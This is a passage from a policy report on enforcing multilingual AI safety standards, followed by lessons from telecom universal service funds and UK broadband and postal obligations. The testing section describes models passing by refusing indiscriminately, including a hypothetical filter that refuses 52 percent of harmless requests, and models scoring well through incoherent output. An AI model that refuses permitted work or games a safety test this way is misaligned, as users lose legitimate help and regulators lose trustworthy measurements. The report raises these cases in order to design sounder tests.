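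| Acceptable and passed | 855 | 760 |
| Unacceptable but passed | 40 | 160 |
| Apparent score | 89.5% | 92% |
| True score | 90% | 80% |

If the pass mark were 90 percent, the model would wrongly fail in language A, where it just meets the standard, and wrongly pass in language B, where one in five responses is unacceptable. A larger test would not correct these errors and would make the regulator more confident in them.

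Native speakers can correct the scores by grading a sample of responses that the judge has also graded. Their grades show how often the judge is right about acceptable and unacceptable responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

True score = (apparent score + share of unacceptable responses caught − 1) / (share of acceptable responses passed + share of unacceptable responses caught − 1)

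For language A, this gives (0.895 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.495 / 0.55, or 90 percent. For language B, it gives (0.92 + 0.20 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.20 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.15, or 80 percent.

The correction is much less precise in language B, because dividing by 0.15 magnifies any error in the apparent score nearly sevenfold. Suppose the judge grades 1,825 responses in each language and native speakers check a separate random sample of 500. By Lee and colleagues' method, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 5 points in language A and 18 points in language B. If the regulator used only the 500 human grades, the margins would be about 2.6 points in language A and 3.5 in language B. An automated judge is worth using only if it is fairly accurate in the language, and the regulator needs native speakers to check its accuracy.

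Research audits are usually too small for this purpose. *IndicSafe* had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 of the automated judge's 60,000 labels, which is only 25 responses per model in each language. The full sample can show that the judge is broadly reasonable, but 25 responses are too few to support a fine for one model's performance in Odia.

Human grades are also uncertain. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an automated judge labelled 1,050 exchanges, and all three agreed on 90.3 percent of them. The two people disagreed with each other more often than the judge disagreed with one of them. When the pass mark is 95 percent, this much disagreement could decide whether a company passes. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an earlier summary of the joint test by the International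 Network of AI Safety Institutes, recommends more detailed grading criteria because reviewers found room for interpretation even within a single language. A regulator should publish such criteria before the test, along with a procedure for settling disagreements.

### Responses that make no sense

A model can also score well because its responses are useless. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. An automated judge sorted the responses into refusals, harmful help and unclear responses (incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language).

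| Model | Harmful help in English | Harmful help in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 71 |

If every response that gives no harmful help counts as harmless, Aya scores 83 percent in English and 96 percent in Somali. It would meet a 95 percent minimum in Somali, which it can barely write, but not in English, which it handles well. On 50 harmless Somali questions, only 2 percent of its responses were helpful.

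These are old, small models, and Dahir did most of the human checking alone, so the figures are weak evidence about leading products. A regulator could count unclear responses separately and also refuse to accept a safety score until the model answers most harmless questions intelligibly.

### Passing by refusing more

The test also needs harmless requests, because otherwise a company could pass by making its model refuse more. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 10 percent of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 4 percent of harmless ones. The developer adds a filter that blocks half of all requests on sensitive subjects at random. Harmful help falls to 5 percent, so the model meets a 95 percent standard. But it now refuses 52 percent of harmless requests, and it is no better at telling them from harmful ones. The law should therefore require a model to meet two limits in each language,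 such as giving harmless responses to at least 95 percent of harmful requests and refusing at most 5 percent of harmless ones.

The legitimate prompts have to resemble harmful ones, or the over-refusal limit will be too easy to meet. *How I Aligned Your Model* measures over-refusal in each language with harmless requests that closely match harmful ones. A tester might pair a question about how to poison a well with one about how to tell whether a well is poisoned.

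Refusals are harder to count outside English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that the program supplied with a widely used over-refusal test recognised refusals only in English. To test models in French and German, the study compiled new lists of phrases from refusals the models had written, because translated English phrases might not match the models' wording.

### The pass mark and the next version

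A model whose true rate is exactly 95 percent will score below 95 percent on about half of all tests. The regulator therefore has to decide whether it must prove a breach or the company must prove compliance. On a test of 1,825 prompts, the first rule would let the regulator act only when a model scores below about 94 percent, and the second would require a score of about 96 percent. The lower threshold is fairer to companies, but a model with a true rate of 94 percent would fall below it only about half the time.

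Testing many languages also produces false alarms. A model that exactly meets the standard in all 50 languages has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the lower mark in each one, and so a 72 percent chance of failing in at least one. If the regulator retested every failed language with new prompts and acted only on a second failure, the chance of a false alarm would drop to about 3 percent.

The regulator would have to repeat the test for each release. Testing four versions a year would produce 365,000 responses, or twice that with an equal number of legitimate requests. The regulator could reduce this work by running the full test once a year and the smaller comparison of 1,055 prompts on other versions, or by testing fewer languages in depth, as in the tiers that the industry has proposed. It should keep the grading criteria and graders the same, as the International Network for Advanced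 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises for any comparison. If the regulator switches to a stricter automated judge between versions, an unchanged model can appear to have become less safe.

### What a test in Albanian takes

A recent dataset gives some idea of the work one language requires. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 prompts in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. An annotator wrote them directly in Albanian as short messages that a user might send, and a project manager reviewed them all. They cover 11 subjects, including self-harm, violence, health and family abuse, with 200 to 395 prompts on each.

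Zaghouani and colleagues do not report how long this took. At an assumed five minutes to write each prompt and two to review it, the work would take about 340 hours. A compliance test would also need legitimate requests, which the dataset lacks. Writing an equal number of these would bring the total to about 690 hours. Three people grading one model's responses to all the prompts, at two minutes per response, would add 590 hours. The(full) total would be about 1,280 hours, or eight months' work for one person, and the grading would have to be repeated for each new version of the model.

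The dataset is large enough to estimate an overall rate of 95 percent to within 0.8 percentage points. For a subject with 200 prompts, such as family abuse, the margin is about three points. An Albanian regulator could therefore enforce an overall pass mark with a test of this size, but would have trouble enforcing a separate one for each subject.

The prompts are also all in Standard Albanian and do not systematically cover slang or the two main dialect groups, Gheg in the north and Tosk in the south. Zaghouani and colleagues call this a significant gap, because people often express harmful ideas in dialect and informal speech. Adding Gheg, Tosk and slang would require more writers and graders, and Albanian, with 7.5 million speakers, already has far more speakers than most languages.

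### Which harms a regulator could enforce now

The easiest duties to enforce are those an inspector can check with a yes-or-no question. For example, an inspector can check in minutes whether a chatbot gives a suicidal user in Lagos a working Nigerian helpline. A duty to refuse clear requests for help with violence or other serious crimes is also a good candidate, in languages with enough native speakers to grade the responses. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six automated judges assess the same responses in English and five other languages. Most judges gave fairly consistent safety verdicts across languages on violence, crime and self-harm.

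A general duty to give safe medical, legal or financial advice is not enforceable yet, because the judges disagreed about what counts as safe. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the English responses in these fields unsafe, on the grounds that an AI model should not give such advice at all. Verdicts on cultural sensitivity were the least reliable, so companies could publish those scores but should not be fined over them.

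Regulators could still enforce parts of the duty on advice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges assessing advice were most consistent across languages about explicit features of the text, such as whether a response contains a warning. A rule could require a chatbot to tell anyone with symptoms like those of the refugee with chest pain to see a doctor, and a native speaker could grade the response in seconds. Such rules would protect people only in situations that regulators had anticipated, and a model could satisfy the rules with a warning followed by bad advice.

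Very rare, catastrophic harms need a different kind of proof. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 consecutive harmless responses rule out a harm rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 responses, so no practical set of prompts could show that a model never helps anyone make a biological weapon. Skilled testers who adapt their attacks can learn much more from each attempt. A regulator could also prohibit such help outright and treat one reproducible failure in any language as a breach, which would let it punish proven failures but not certify that a model is safe.

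## What universal service funds achieved

Telecommunications regulators have used levies to pay for unprofitable services since the 1990s, and their experience is the closest available guide to what a shared fund for AI safety might achieve. Most funds have collected money, but spending it well has been harder. Some governments left most of it unspent, and others paid companies to serve people who would have had a telephone anyway.

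### From levy to payment in the United States

The FCC set up the Universal Service Fund (USF) in 1997 to replace hidden subsidies. As the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) explains, regulators had kept long-distance, business and city prices above cost so that telephone companies could charge rural households less. A New York brokerage that made many long-distance calls, for example, helped pay for local service in the small town of Fishkill. That arrangement suited regulated monopolies, but once Congress opened the market in 1996, a new competitor could have undercut the inflated price the brokerage paid.

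The fund made the subsidy visible. Every quarter the fund's non-profit administrator, USAC, estimates the programmes' costs and adds up the revenue that telephone companies expect from interstate and international service. The FCC reviews both figures and uses them to set the contribution factor, the percentage of that revenue each company must pay. USAC then bills the companies, which may pass the charge on to their customers.

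The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) shows the arithmetic for July to September 2026. The programmes needed $2.00 billion, and the companies expected revenue of $7.22 billion. That revenue included the levy they would collect from customers, and the FCC does not charge the levy on itself. It therefore took off about 28 percent, a deduction listed in USAC's *Contribution Factors*, which left $5.21 billion:

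$2.00 billion / $5.21 billion = 38.4 percent

A small allowance for unpaid bills brought the rate to 38.8 percent. A customer who spent $10 on interstate calls would have paid another $3.88 for the levy.

The money goes to four programmes. The payment figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund and Related FCC Broadband Programs* (2026).

| Programme | What it pays for | 2022 | 2024 |
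|---|---|---|---|
| High Cost | Networks in rural and other expensive areas | $4.2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Schools and Libraries (E-Rate) | Discounts of 20 to 90 percent on internet service | $2.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Lifeline | Usually $9.25 a month off a low-income household's bill | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Rural Health Care | Discounts for rural clinics and hospitals | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

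USAC generally pays the company that provides the service, not the person who uses it. If a school has an 80 percent discount on a monthly bill of $1,000, it pays $200 and the fund covers $800. In rural areas, a company may receive support for many years in return for reaching a set number of homes by certain dates.

### Why the rate keeps rising

Companies paid 17.9 percent of the revenue subject to the levy in the second quarter of 2016 and 37.0 percent in the same quarter of 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base*, 2026). The rate is 42.0 percent for the last quarter of 2026 (USAC, *Announcements*, 2026) and will rise to 48.3 percent in January 2027, the third record in a row (Neenan, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*, 2026).

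Higher spending does not explain the increase in the rate. The fund paid out $7.82 billion in 2014 and $8.45 billion in 2025, a rise smaller than inflation. The rate set a record in the third quarter of 2026 even though the FCC cut its estimate of what the programmes needed by $125 million (Casper, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter*). If the rate doubles while spending stays about level, the revenue on which companies pay it must have roughly halved.

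Congress based the levy on telecommunications services, which in practice means voice calls and not broadband. When a household replaces its landline with internet calls, it stops paying the levy on that spending. A company that sells calls and data together has a reason to attribute as much of the bill as it can to data. The higher the rate, the stronger the incentive to do either.

The average household is less burdened than the rate suggests. Its payments to the fund have changed little in recent years because it spends less on the services that carry the charge. But people who still depend on interstate calls pay a great deal, and a levy that takes nearly half the revenue of a shrinking market cannot continue indefinitely.

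Congress could extend the levy to broadband revenue, which would lower the rate but add a charge to internet bills. It could also include companies that earn money over the network, such as Google and Netflix, but they reply that they already invest in infrastructure and that the FCC has no authority to regulate them. Data centres are another possible source. In *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook*, Keith (2026) reported in October that former FCC officials and broadband advocates have discussed making cloud companies and other heavy users of the network contribute. AI companies might then be paying for rural broadband before any government had asked them to pay for safety tests in languages such as Hausa.

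Congress could instead pay for the programmes from general taxation, which would spread the cost most widely, but the money could stop at any time. The Affordable Connectivity Program took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of poorer households. It closed in June 2024, when the $14.2 billion Congress had given it ran out. Lifeline is less generous, but its levy has kept it going.

### The Supreme Court case and its sequel

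Consumers' Research, a free-market campaign group, argued that the levy was a tax and that Congress could not let an agency raise a tax without a numerical limit. It also objected to the role of USAC, a private company. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed that the two features together were unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion relied on the 1996 act's requirement that contributions be "sufficient" to support the programmes, which means the FCC may collect neither less nor more than they need. That requirement limits the FCC because Congress also described whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it may subsidise. A numerical cap would have been a poor substitute, since Congress could have set it too high to constrain the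 FCC. The Court also found that USAC only gives advice and does routine work, while the FCC makes the decisions.

Consumers' Research then won with a different argument on 15 October 2026. Clement (2026), in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote for three Fifth Circuit judges that the FCC had broken the Government Corporation Control Act, which bars agencies from creating corporations unless Congress specifically authorises them. The judges cancelled the rate for the last quarter of 2025. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, point out that the decision directly affects only that rate, but its reasoning threatens the body that has run the fund for nearly 30 years.

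On 30 November, the FCC asked all 17 of the court's judges to rehear the case. The decision is due to take effect in the second week of December, which the FCC has warned could immediately disrupt the fund (Neenan, 2026, *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*). Congress could remove the problem by naming an administrator in law. A bipartisan group of members has worked on wider reform for years and was nearing a first draft in October (Neenan, 2026, *USF Working Group ‘Getting Closer and Closer’ to Discussion Draft*).

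Nobody can say with much confidence how well USAC has done its job. When the FCC made USAC the permanent administrator in 1998, it intended to review the company's performance, but the FCC's *Maximizing Efficiencies in Universal Service Administration* (2026), a reform proposal published in August, acknowledges that no formal review ever took place.

### What the money bought

Economists have tried to estimate how many Americans have a telephone because of the fund, which is different from how many it subsidizes. Suppose a fund gives $500 a year towards each of 1,000 rural telephones, $500,000 in all. If 990 of those households would have kept their telephones at full price, the fund has added only ten subscribers, at $50,000 each a year.

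In 2000 Gregory Rosston and Bradley Wimmer estimated that ending the subsidies for high-cost areas would reduce the share of households with a telephone by only about half a percentage point. Most rural families valued a telephone enough to pay more for it, and many were not poor. Thomas Hazlett and Scott Wallsten reached a similar conclusion in 2013. They counted $64 billion in High Cost payments between 1998 and 2012 and calculated that the money had extended voice service to at most 0.5 percent of households, at a cost of at least $106,000 each, or about $7,000 a year. Wallsten had earlier found that about 59 cents of each subsidy dollar went towards the subsidized companies' general and administrative costs.

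These estimates leave out some benefits. Households that would have kept their telephones anyway paid less for them, and rural companies used part of the money to improve lines that later carried broadband. It is also hard to know how many people in the remotest places would have given up service at prices no company had ever charged them. But even a large error would not change the conclusion. If the subsidy had kept five times as many households connected as Hazlett and Wallsten calculated, each would still have cost about $21,000.

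Help for poor households did more. In a 2014 study using data from 2000, Daniel Ackerberg, Rosston, Wimmer and colleagues estimated that without Lifeline and its companion programme, Link-Up, the share of low-income households with a telephone would have been 4.1 percentage points lower. Link-Up, which reduced the one-off charge for installing a telephone, gained more subscribers per dollar than Lifeline's monthly discount, and automatic enrolment increased the programmes' effect. These programmes probably did more because they spent their money on people whom the price was keeping from having a telephone.

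But Lifeline has had serious faults. Only 19 percent of eligible households use it. For years the FCC relied on telephone companies to check whether customers qualified, even though the companies earned a subsidy for every customer they accepted. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, could not confirm the eligibility of about 36 percent of the 3.5 million subscribers it checked. The FCC has since moved most of these checks to a central system.

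E-Rate clearly achieved its aim of expanding internet access in schools. Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan found that by 2000 it had given California's public schools about two-thirds more classrooms with internet access than they would otherwise have had. But they found no measurable improvement in pupils' test scores, and Hazlett, Wallsten and a co-author later found none in North Carolina either. An AI fund could similarly pay for excellent test sets without improving safety if developers did nothing with the results.

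### The auction that promised too much

In 2020 the FCC had companies compete for rural subsidies in its Rural Digital Opportunity Fund auction. The subsidy for each area started at a maximum and fell each round as companies bid against each other, with an advantage for those that promised faster connections. The results looked excellent that December. Nearly 200 bidders had won $9.2 billion over ten years to connect 5.2 million homes and businesses, when the FCC had been prepared to spend $16 billion.

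The FCC examined the winners' finances and engineering plans in detail only after the bidding. The biggest winner was LTD Broadband, a small internet provider that had won $1.32 billion to serve about 528,000 locations in 15 states, mostly with very fast fibre. SpaceX had won $886 million for its Starlink satellite service. In August 2022 the FCC rejected both. It doubted that LTD could build on such a scale and that Starlink would reach the speeds it had promised. SpaceX objected strongly, and Starlink's growth since makes the decision to reject it look harsher than it did at the time.

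Other winners withdrew or failed to meet the conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, awards worth $3.3 billion and covering 1.9 million locations were in default by January 2025. That is more than a third of the auction, whether measured in dollars or locations. The two rejected bids alone were worth $2.2 billion. The FCC had also relied on poor maps. In 2021 it asked 197 winners to consider giving up money for places that already had service or seemed not to need it, such as parking lots and airports.

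This kind of auction tends to favour the company that has most underestimated its costs. If three companies guess that a network will cost $8 million, $10 million and $12 million, and the true cost is $10 million, the first will probably win and then lose money. Construction costs rose during the pandemic, which made such mistakes worse, and some of the companies that defaulted blamed the increase.

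The FCC did not pay the bidders it rejected, so the failure wasted rural residents' time more than the fund's money. The FCC had named no runners-up, so nobody was waiting to take over an abandoned area. A separate $42.45 billion federal broadband programme could include locations whose winners had defaulted by 6 June 2025, but not those that lost their provider later. People in the excluded locations would have been better off if nobody had promised them a connection in 2020.

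### Levies that governments did not spend

The most common complaint about universal service funds in many lower-income countries is that they do not spend their money. A 2013 survey of 64 funds by the GSMA, a trade association for mobile operators, found that more than a third had never paid out any of the money they had collected, and that the funds together held over $11 billion. An International Telecommunication Union (ITU) study that year also found many funds inactive or nearly inactive. Some could legally support fixed telephones but not mobile networks or broadband, which people had come to want more.

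The GSMA's members pay these levies and would like lower ones, so the GSMA has an interest in showing that the funds fail. But the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition that campaigns for cheaper access, supports such funds and found much the same thing. In 2018 it estimated that African funds were holding about $408 million unspent.

India's fund is the largest example. The government set it up in 2002 and required operators to pay 5 percent of their adjusted revenue. The money went into the government's general account, and the fund could use it only when parliament voted to release it. By 2021 the official balance was nearly 600 billion rupees, or about $8 billion. Much of this existed only on paper, because a government can use levy money held in its general account to reduce its borrowing. Brazil began collecting a levy in 2001 and spent almost none of it on telecommunications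 for nearly two decades.

India also had trouble with the projects it did pay for. In the early auctions for village telephones, the state-owned company BSNL faced little competition and won most regions at or near the maximum subsidy. In 2011 the government began a plan to bring fibre to 250,000 village councils by 2013, but it missed that deadline and several later ones. In 2023 ministers approved another 1.39 trillion rupees, about $17 billion, to improve and extend the network. Meanwhile, hundreds of millions of rural Indians had got mobile phones, mostly because private operators were competing for customers.

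Nigeria's fund, which began work in 2006, has been more active. The regulator collects up to 2.5 percent of operators' net revenue and gives the fund 40 percent of that, or about 1 percent of revenue. The fund has subsidised rural base stations and computers for schools. By the regulator's count, the number of Nigerians living without network coverage fell from about 37 million in 2013 to about 27 million in 2022, even though the population grew. The fund accounts for only part of this drop, because operators were also expanding without subsidies. The communications minister chairs the fund's board, which leaves its choice of projects open to political pressure.

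### Why Chile's auctions worked

In 1994 about 15 percent of Chileans lived in places without a telephone. Chile's government created a fund that year to bring public payphones to these places, and by 2002 the share had fallen to about 1 percent. Björn Wellenius, who studied the programme for the World Bank, reported that it had supported payphones in some 6,000 localities with about 2.2 million inhabitants. The subsidies came to less than $22 million, or roughly $10 per inhabitant, which is very little for what they achieved. This figure is not comparable with the $106,000 for an American household, since a village payphone provides much less service than a telephone at home.

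The government first asked regions which places needed a telephone. Officials then compared costs and benefits, and put a project out to tender only if it was worthwhile for society but would lose money for a company. The expected loss became the maximum subsidy. Suppose a group of villages would cost $100,000 to serve and bring in $70,000. The government would offer no more than $30,000, and a company with cheaper equipment might ask for $10,000. Some bidders asked for no subsidy, because the contract also gave them a licence and radio frequencies that they could use to sell other services in the area.

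Several features of these auctions protected the government from the problems the FCC had in 2020. Payphones are simple, and an inspector can tell whether one works. The government paid a single sum once the telephones were in place, and the company then had to keep them running for years. The contracts were also small enough that one failure could not leave a third of the programme without a provider. Most importantly, there was real competition, because Chile had privatised its telephone companies and opened the market, whereas in India one state company had most of the rural network.

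At least one of the programme's main rural operators later ran into financial trouble, and mobile phones soon made most of the payphones unnecessary. Chile was also richer and better administered than many countries that later copied its auctions. Still, a payphone in 1996 was useful to a village that would otherwise have waited years for a mobile signal, and because the subsidy was a single payment, Chile did not have to keep paying for payphones after people stopped using them.

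### Designing a fund that delivers

These cases suggest five features for a new fund, although they come from a handful of countries that differed in many other ways.

A levy needs a broad base that can change as the industry does. The American fund could probably have kept its rate below 20 percent if it had shifted its charge from calls to data as its customers did. A levy on chatbot subscriptions would carry the same risk, because companies could put the chatbot inside a search engine or an office program and report the income as something else. Lawmakers could let a regulator update the definition of taxable revenue, within limits set by statute. The Supreme Court's reasoning suggests that in the United States such a law would be safest if it also clearly defined whom the fund should serve and what it may buy.

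The fund should define what it is buying in terms an inspector can check. Chile bought working payphones in named villages. For much of its history, the High Cost programme instead supported companies' costs, which gave them little reason to reduce those costs and made it hard to say what the public had received. A precise definition can still be the wrong one. E-Rate connected classrooms, but if the aim was better test scores, somebody needed to measure those as well.

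A fund should pay mostly after delivery, once someone with no financial stake in the result has checked the work. Lifeline's early eligibility checks lacked this independence. Paying afterwards shuts out small organisations that cannot borrow, which is a particular problem if the bidders are university departments and volunteer groups. A fund can pay them in stages, with a modest advance and a larger final sum. It should also check bidders' competence before the auction and keep a runner-up in reserve, neither of which the FCC did adequately in 2020.

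Independent management protects the money from ministers who would divert it and companies that would keep it for themselves. India's fund lacked protection from ministers because the treasury held its money. USAC's independence is less clear because an association of telephone companies owns it, but the FCC controls its budget and appoints its board. The evidence for full independence is weaker than for the other features, since government officials ran Chile's fund successfully. Strict rules on which projects qualified left them little room for favouritism. Whatever form the manager takes, the legislature should create it by name, because a court may otherwise rule decades later that it has no legal basis.

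A government must decide whether a programme is still worth funding when it reaches its end date. Chile's law originally gave its fund four years, and the legislature later renewed it for new purposes. The American fund has no end date, and officials can postpone those of individual schemes. In November the FCC was preparing to extend one form of rural support for two years beyond its planned end in December 2026, according to Law360's *FCC To Vote On Extending Rural Broadband Support Fund*. End dates also suit construction better than work that must be repeated regularly, such as safety tests. For such work, a legislature could keep the levy permanent, give every contract a fixed term, and require an outside review before it renews the programme.

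## What service obligations and build-out mandates achieved

A fund pays companies to provide a service, while an obligation or build-out mandate requires them to provide it. Companies usually look for the cheapest way to comply with a requirement, so the service the public gets can depend on seemingly minor legal details, such as how to divide the cost of one cable between ten houses.

### How Britain imposed a broadband duty

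The British government began by defining the service in a 2018 order. The order gave people the right to request a broadband connection with a download speed of at least 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s) and an upload speed of at least 1 Mbit/s. It also limited delay and congestion and required a monthly allowance of at least 100 gigabytes.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, then had to make particular companies responsible. According to Ofcom's *Approach to high excess costs under the broadband universal service* (2021), the regulator designated BT, the former state telephone monopoly, in 2019 for the whole country except Hull, where it designated the local company KCOM. It set conditions for both on prices, delivery times, complaints and reporting. The right took effect in March 2020.

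A home or business qualifies only if it cannot get an affordable service of that quality and no publicly funded scheme will reach it within a year. Ofcom first set the limit for an affordable service at £45 a month, which rose with inflation to £54 by 2023. BT must build the connection free of charge if it costs up to £3,400 before tax. Above that, the customer must pay the excess to be connected. According to DSIT's *Digital Connectivity* (2023), a consultation by the UK's technology ministry, the government copied the £3,400 limit from the older telephone obligation. Consultants had estimated that the most expensive homes to connect could cost £45,000 each.

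Ofcom can make other telecommunications companies share the cost if the duty places an unfair financial burden on BT. It can also fine BT up to 10 percent of the turnover of the relevant business if BT breaks the conditions.

### Ten homes and one cable

A cable to one remote house usually passes others, so BT needs a rule for dividing the cost. Suppose a cable that could serve ten eligible homes costs £42,000. Under Ofcom's conditions, BT assumes that 70 percent of them will eventually sign up, so it divides the cost by seven, which gives £6,000 per home. BT pays the first £3,400, and a customer who wants the connection pays the remaining £2,600. Once one customer agrees to pay, BT must start building.

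BT instead tried to recover the excess for the whole build from the first customer to order, which in this example would have been £18,200. Ofcom opened an investigation in October 2020, and BT agreed to refund customers and reissue its quotes. Ofcom's *Investigation into BT's compliance with its obligations* (2020) records that the case closed in November 2021 without a finding on whether BT had broken the rules.

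BT had reason to worry that if only one household paid its £2,600, BT would have spent £42,000 on a cable with one customer. Ofcom accepted this argument for the most expensive builds. Where the excess is more than £5,000 per home, BT may now wait to build until customers have agreed to cover all of it. If the cable to the same ten homes cost £140,000, the excess would be £16,600 per home, and BT could wait until customers had agreed to pay £116,200 in total. Ofcom thought the change would affect few people, because it expected very few to pay more than £5,000 anyway.

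### What the broadband duty delivered

By 2023, about one in six eligible requests had led to an order, according to DSIT's figures.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests to BT | 26,865 |
| Eligible requests | 10,134 |
| Orders | 1,707 |
| Homes and businesses connected | Just under or over 7,000 |
| Complaints | 686 |

Connections outnumbered orders because one order can bring a cable to several homes. There were two complaints for every five orders, and 161 of the complaints went to the ombudsman.

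Cost explains part of the low take-up. BT estimated in November 2021 that about 66,500 homes and businesses would cost more than £3,400 each to connect. ISPreview's *Biannual April 2026 Progress Update on BT’s 10Mbps UK Broadband USO* (2026) reports that some quotes reach £1 million to £2 million. DSIT also believed that many people who could have had a free connection had never asked for one. Customers need to know about the duty to benefit from it, and BT had little reason to advertise it.

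The number of homes and businesses without decent broadband fell from about 189,000 at the launch to 41,000 in July 2026, the latest figure in *Gigabit broadband reaches 90 Percent of UK as 5G tops 97 Percent* (Jackson, 2026). BT had built connections to just over 9,000 by April 2026, equal to about 6 percent of that fall. Commercial building, subsidised networks and better data account for most of the rest.

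The duty may have achieved more before it took effect than after. In 2019 Ofcom estimated that about 600,000 homes and businesses lacked a decent fixed line. The number eligible for help had fallen to 189,000 by the launch, largely because BT's 4G home broadband reached many of the others. DSIT partly credits the coming obligation, and says KCOM also upgraded its whole network. Nobody can tell how much of this the companies would have done anyway. Some residents found that the 4G service BT expected them to receive was too weak or congested to use.

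The size of the remaining problem depends heavily on which technologies count.

| Technologies counted | Without decent broadband | Date of data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lines only | 294,000 | July 2026 |
| Fixed lines and ground-based wireless | 41,000 | July 2026 |
| All of these and satellite | About 4,000 | January 2026 |

The last figure comes from Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), which attributes it mainly to the falling price of satellite broadband. Once satellite service cost less than the affordability limit, it gave about 35,000 homes and businesses a decent option, nearly four times as many as BT had connected in six years. But BT's connections were usually fibre, which is much faster than the law required.

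The standard is still 10 Mbit/s, although 90 percent of homes can now get 1,000. Lawmakers had tried to keep it from becoming outdated by requiring a review once 75 percent of homes and businesses took a service of at least 30 Mbit/s. Ofcom confirmed in December 2024 that take-up had reached this level. In a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Broadband* (2025), the government said that it would not respond to the 2023 consultation, because the government had changed since then, and that a review would begin "in due course". Jackson (2026) reported in *Report calls for immediate Gov review of UK broadband USO* that the consumer body Consumer Scotland was still calling for an urgent review in September. A legal trigger for a review evidently does little to keep a minimum standard up to date if it sets no deadline.

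### Compensation for the net cost

Britain's compensation rule follows EU law, which defines a company's net cost as the difference between operating with the obligation and operating without it. Regulators subtract the revenue from the extra customers and the less visible benefits of serving everyone, such as a better-known brand. If a company spends €10 million on customers it would otherwise refuse, collects €6 million from them and gains €1.5 million in other benefits, its net cost is €2.5 million.

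The company is not automatically entitled to that money. In a 2010 case brought by the mobile operator Base against Belgium, the EU's Court of Justice held that a net cost is an unfair burden only if it is excessive for the particular company, given its finances, equipment and market share. A loss of €2.5 million might be an unfair burden for a small rural operator but not for a national one with profits of €1 billion. A company with an unfair burden can receive public money or a contribution from the industry. The 2002 directive allowed both, and the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 kept this approach.

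The test stops a dominant company from charging small competitors for a loss it can easily absorb. It also leaves the designated company unsure whether it will recover any of its loss, which gives it a reason to limit the number of expensive connections. Neither British provider had made a claim by October 2023, so Ofcom had never set up the industry fund. DSIT believed the cost to industry had been far below the £1.02 billion officials had forecast.

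### When Royal Mail's letters declined

Britain's postal obligation requires Royal Mail to deliver letters to every address in the country at a uniform price, but people send fewer letters each year. Ofcom's *Reforming the postal service so it delivers what people need* (2025) reports that the number fell from 14.3 billion in 2011/12 to 6.6 billion in 2023/24. Postal workers still have to walk the same streets, so each letter costs more to deliver. Royal Mail lost £419 million in 2022/23 and £348 million the year after.

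Ofcom found that people cared more about price and reliability than speed. From July 2025 it let Royal Mail deliver Second Class letters on alternate weekdays instead of six days a week, which it estimated could save £250 million to £425 million a year. It also lowered the punctuality targets from April 2026 (Royal Mail Wholesale, *Ofcom publishes its decision on universal service reform*). Royal Mail missed the new targets in both of the quarters that followed, according to EconoTimes' *Royal Mail's Second-Quarter Delivery Rates Fall Below Targets* (2026).

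| Service | Old target | New target | First quarter, 2026/27 | Second quarter, 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Class, next working day | 93% | 90% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Second Class, within three working days | 98.5% | 95% | 91.4% | 87.2% |

Fines have not stopped Royal Mail from repeatedly missing its first-class delivery target, Ingham (2026) reports in *Royal Mail set to miss first-class delivery target for fourth year*. Ofcom fined the company £5.6 million in 2023, £10.5 million in 2024 and £21 million in 2025. Royal Mail has postponed part of its reorganisation until after Christmas, so it is too early to call the reform a failure.

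Ofcom cannot keep increasing the fines without taking money from a company it needs to keep the service running. Armstrong's *Royal Mail earnings jump despite employment cost hikes* (2026) reported higher revenue in June, yet by October Ofcom was describing the company's finances as stark, according to Post & Parcel's *Ofcom* (2026). Ofcom has also proposed holding the Second Class stamp price flat in real terms until March 2028, which would limit how much Royal Mail can recover from customers.

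Lowering the targets was defensible, since Ofcom judged that the old ones were stricter than those in comparable European countries and would have meant higher prices. But a company that misses the new targets may expect them to be lowered too. Ofcom tried to protect people from the worst delays, even when the ordinary target is lowered, by adding a target for 99 percent of mail to arrive no more than two days late.

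### Why competition erodes cross-subsidy

Royal Mail charges the same for a letter to a London office as for one to a Scottish island, so its profit on cheap deliveries helps pay for the expensive ones. This is a cross-subsidy, like the one that kept rural American telephone bills low before 1997, and it works only while the profitable customers stay.

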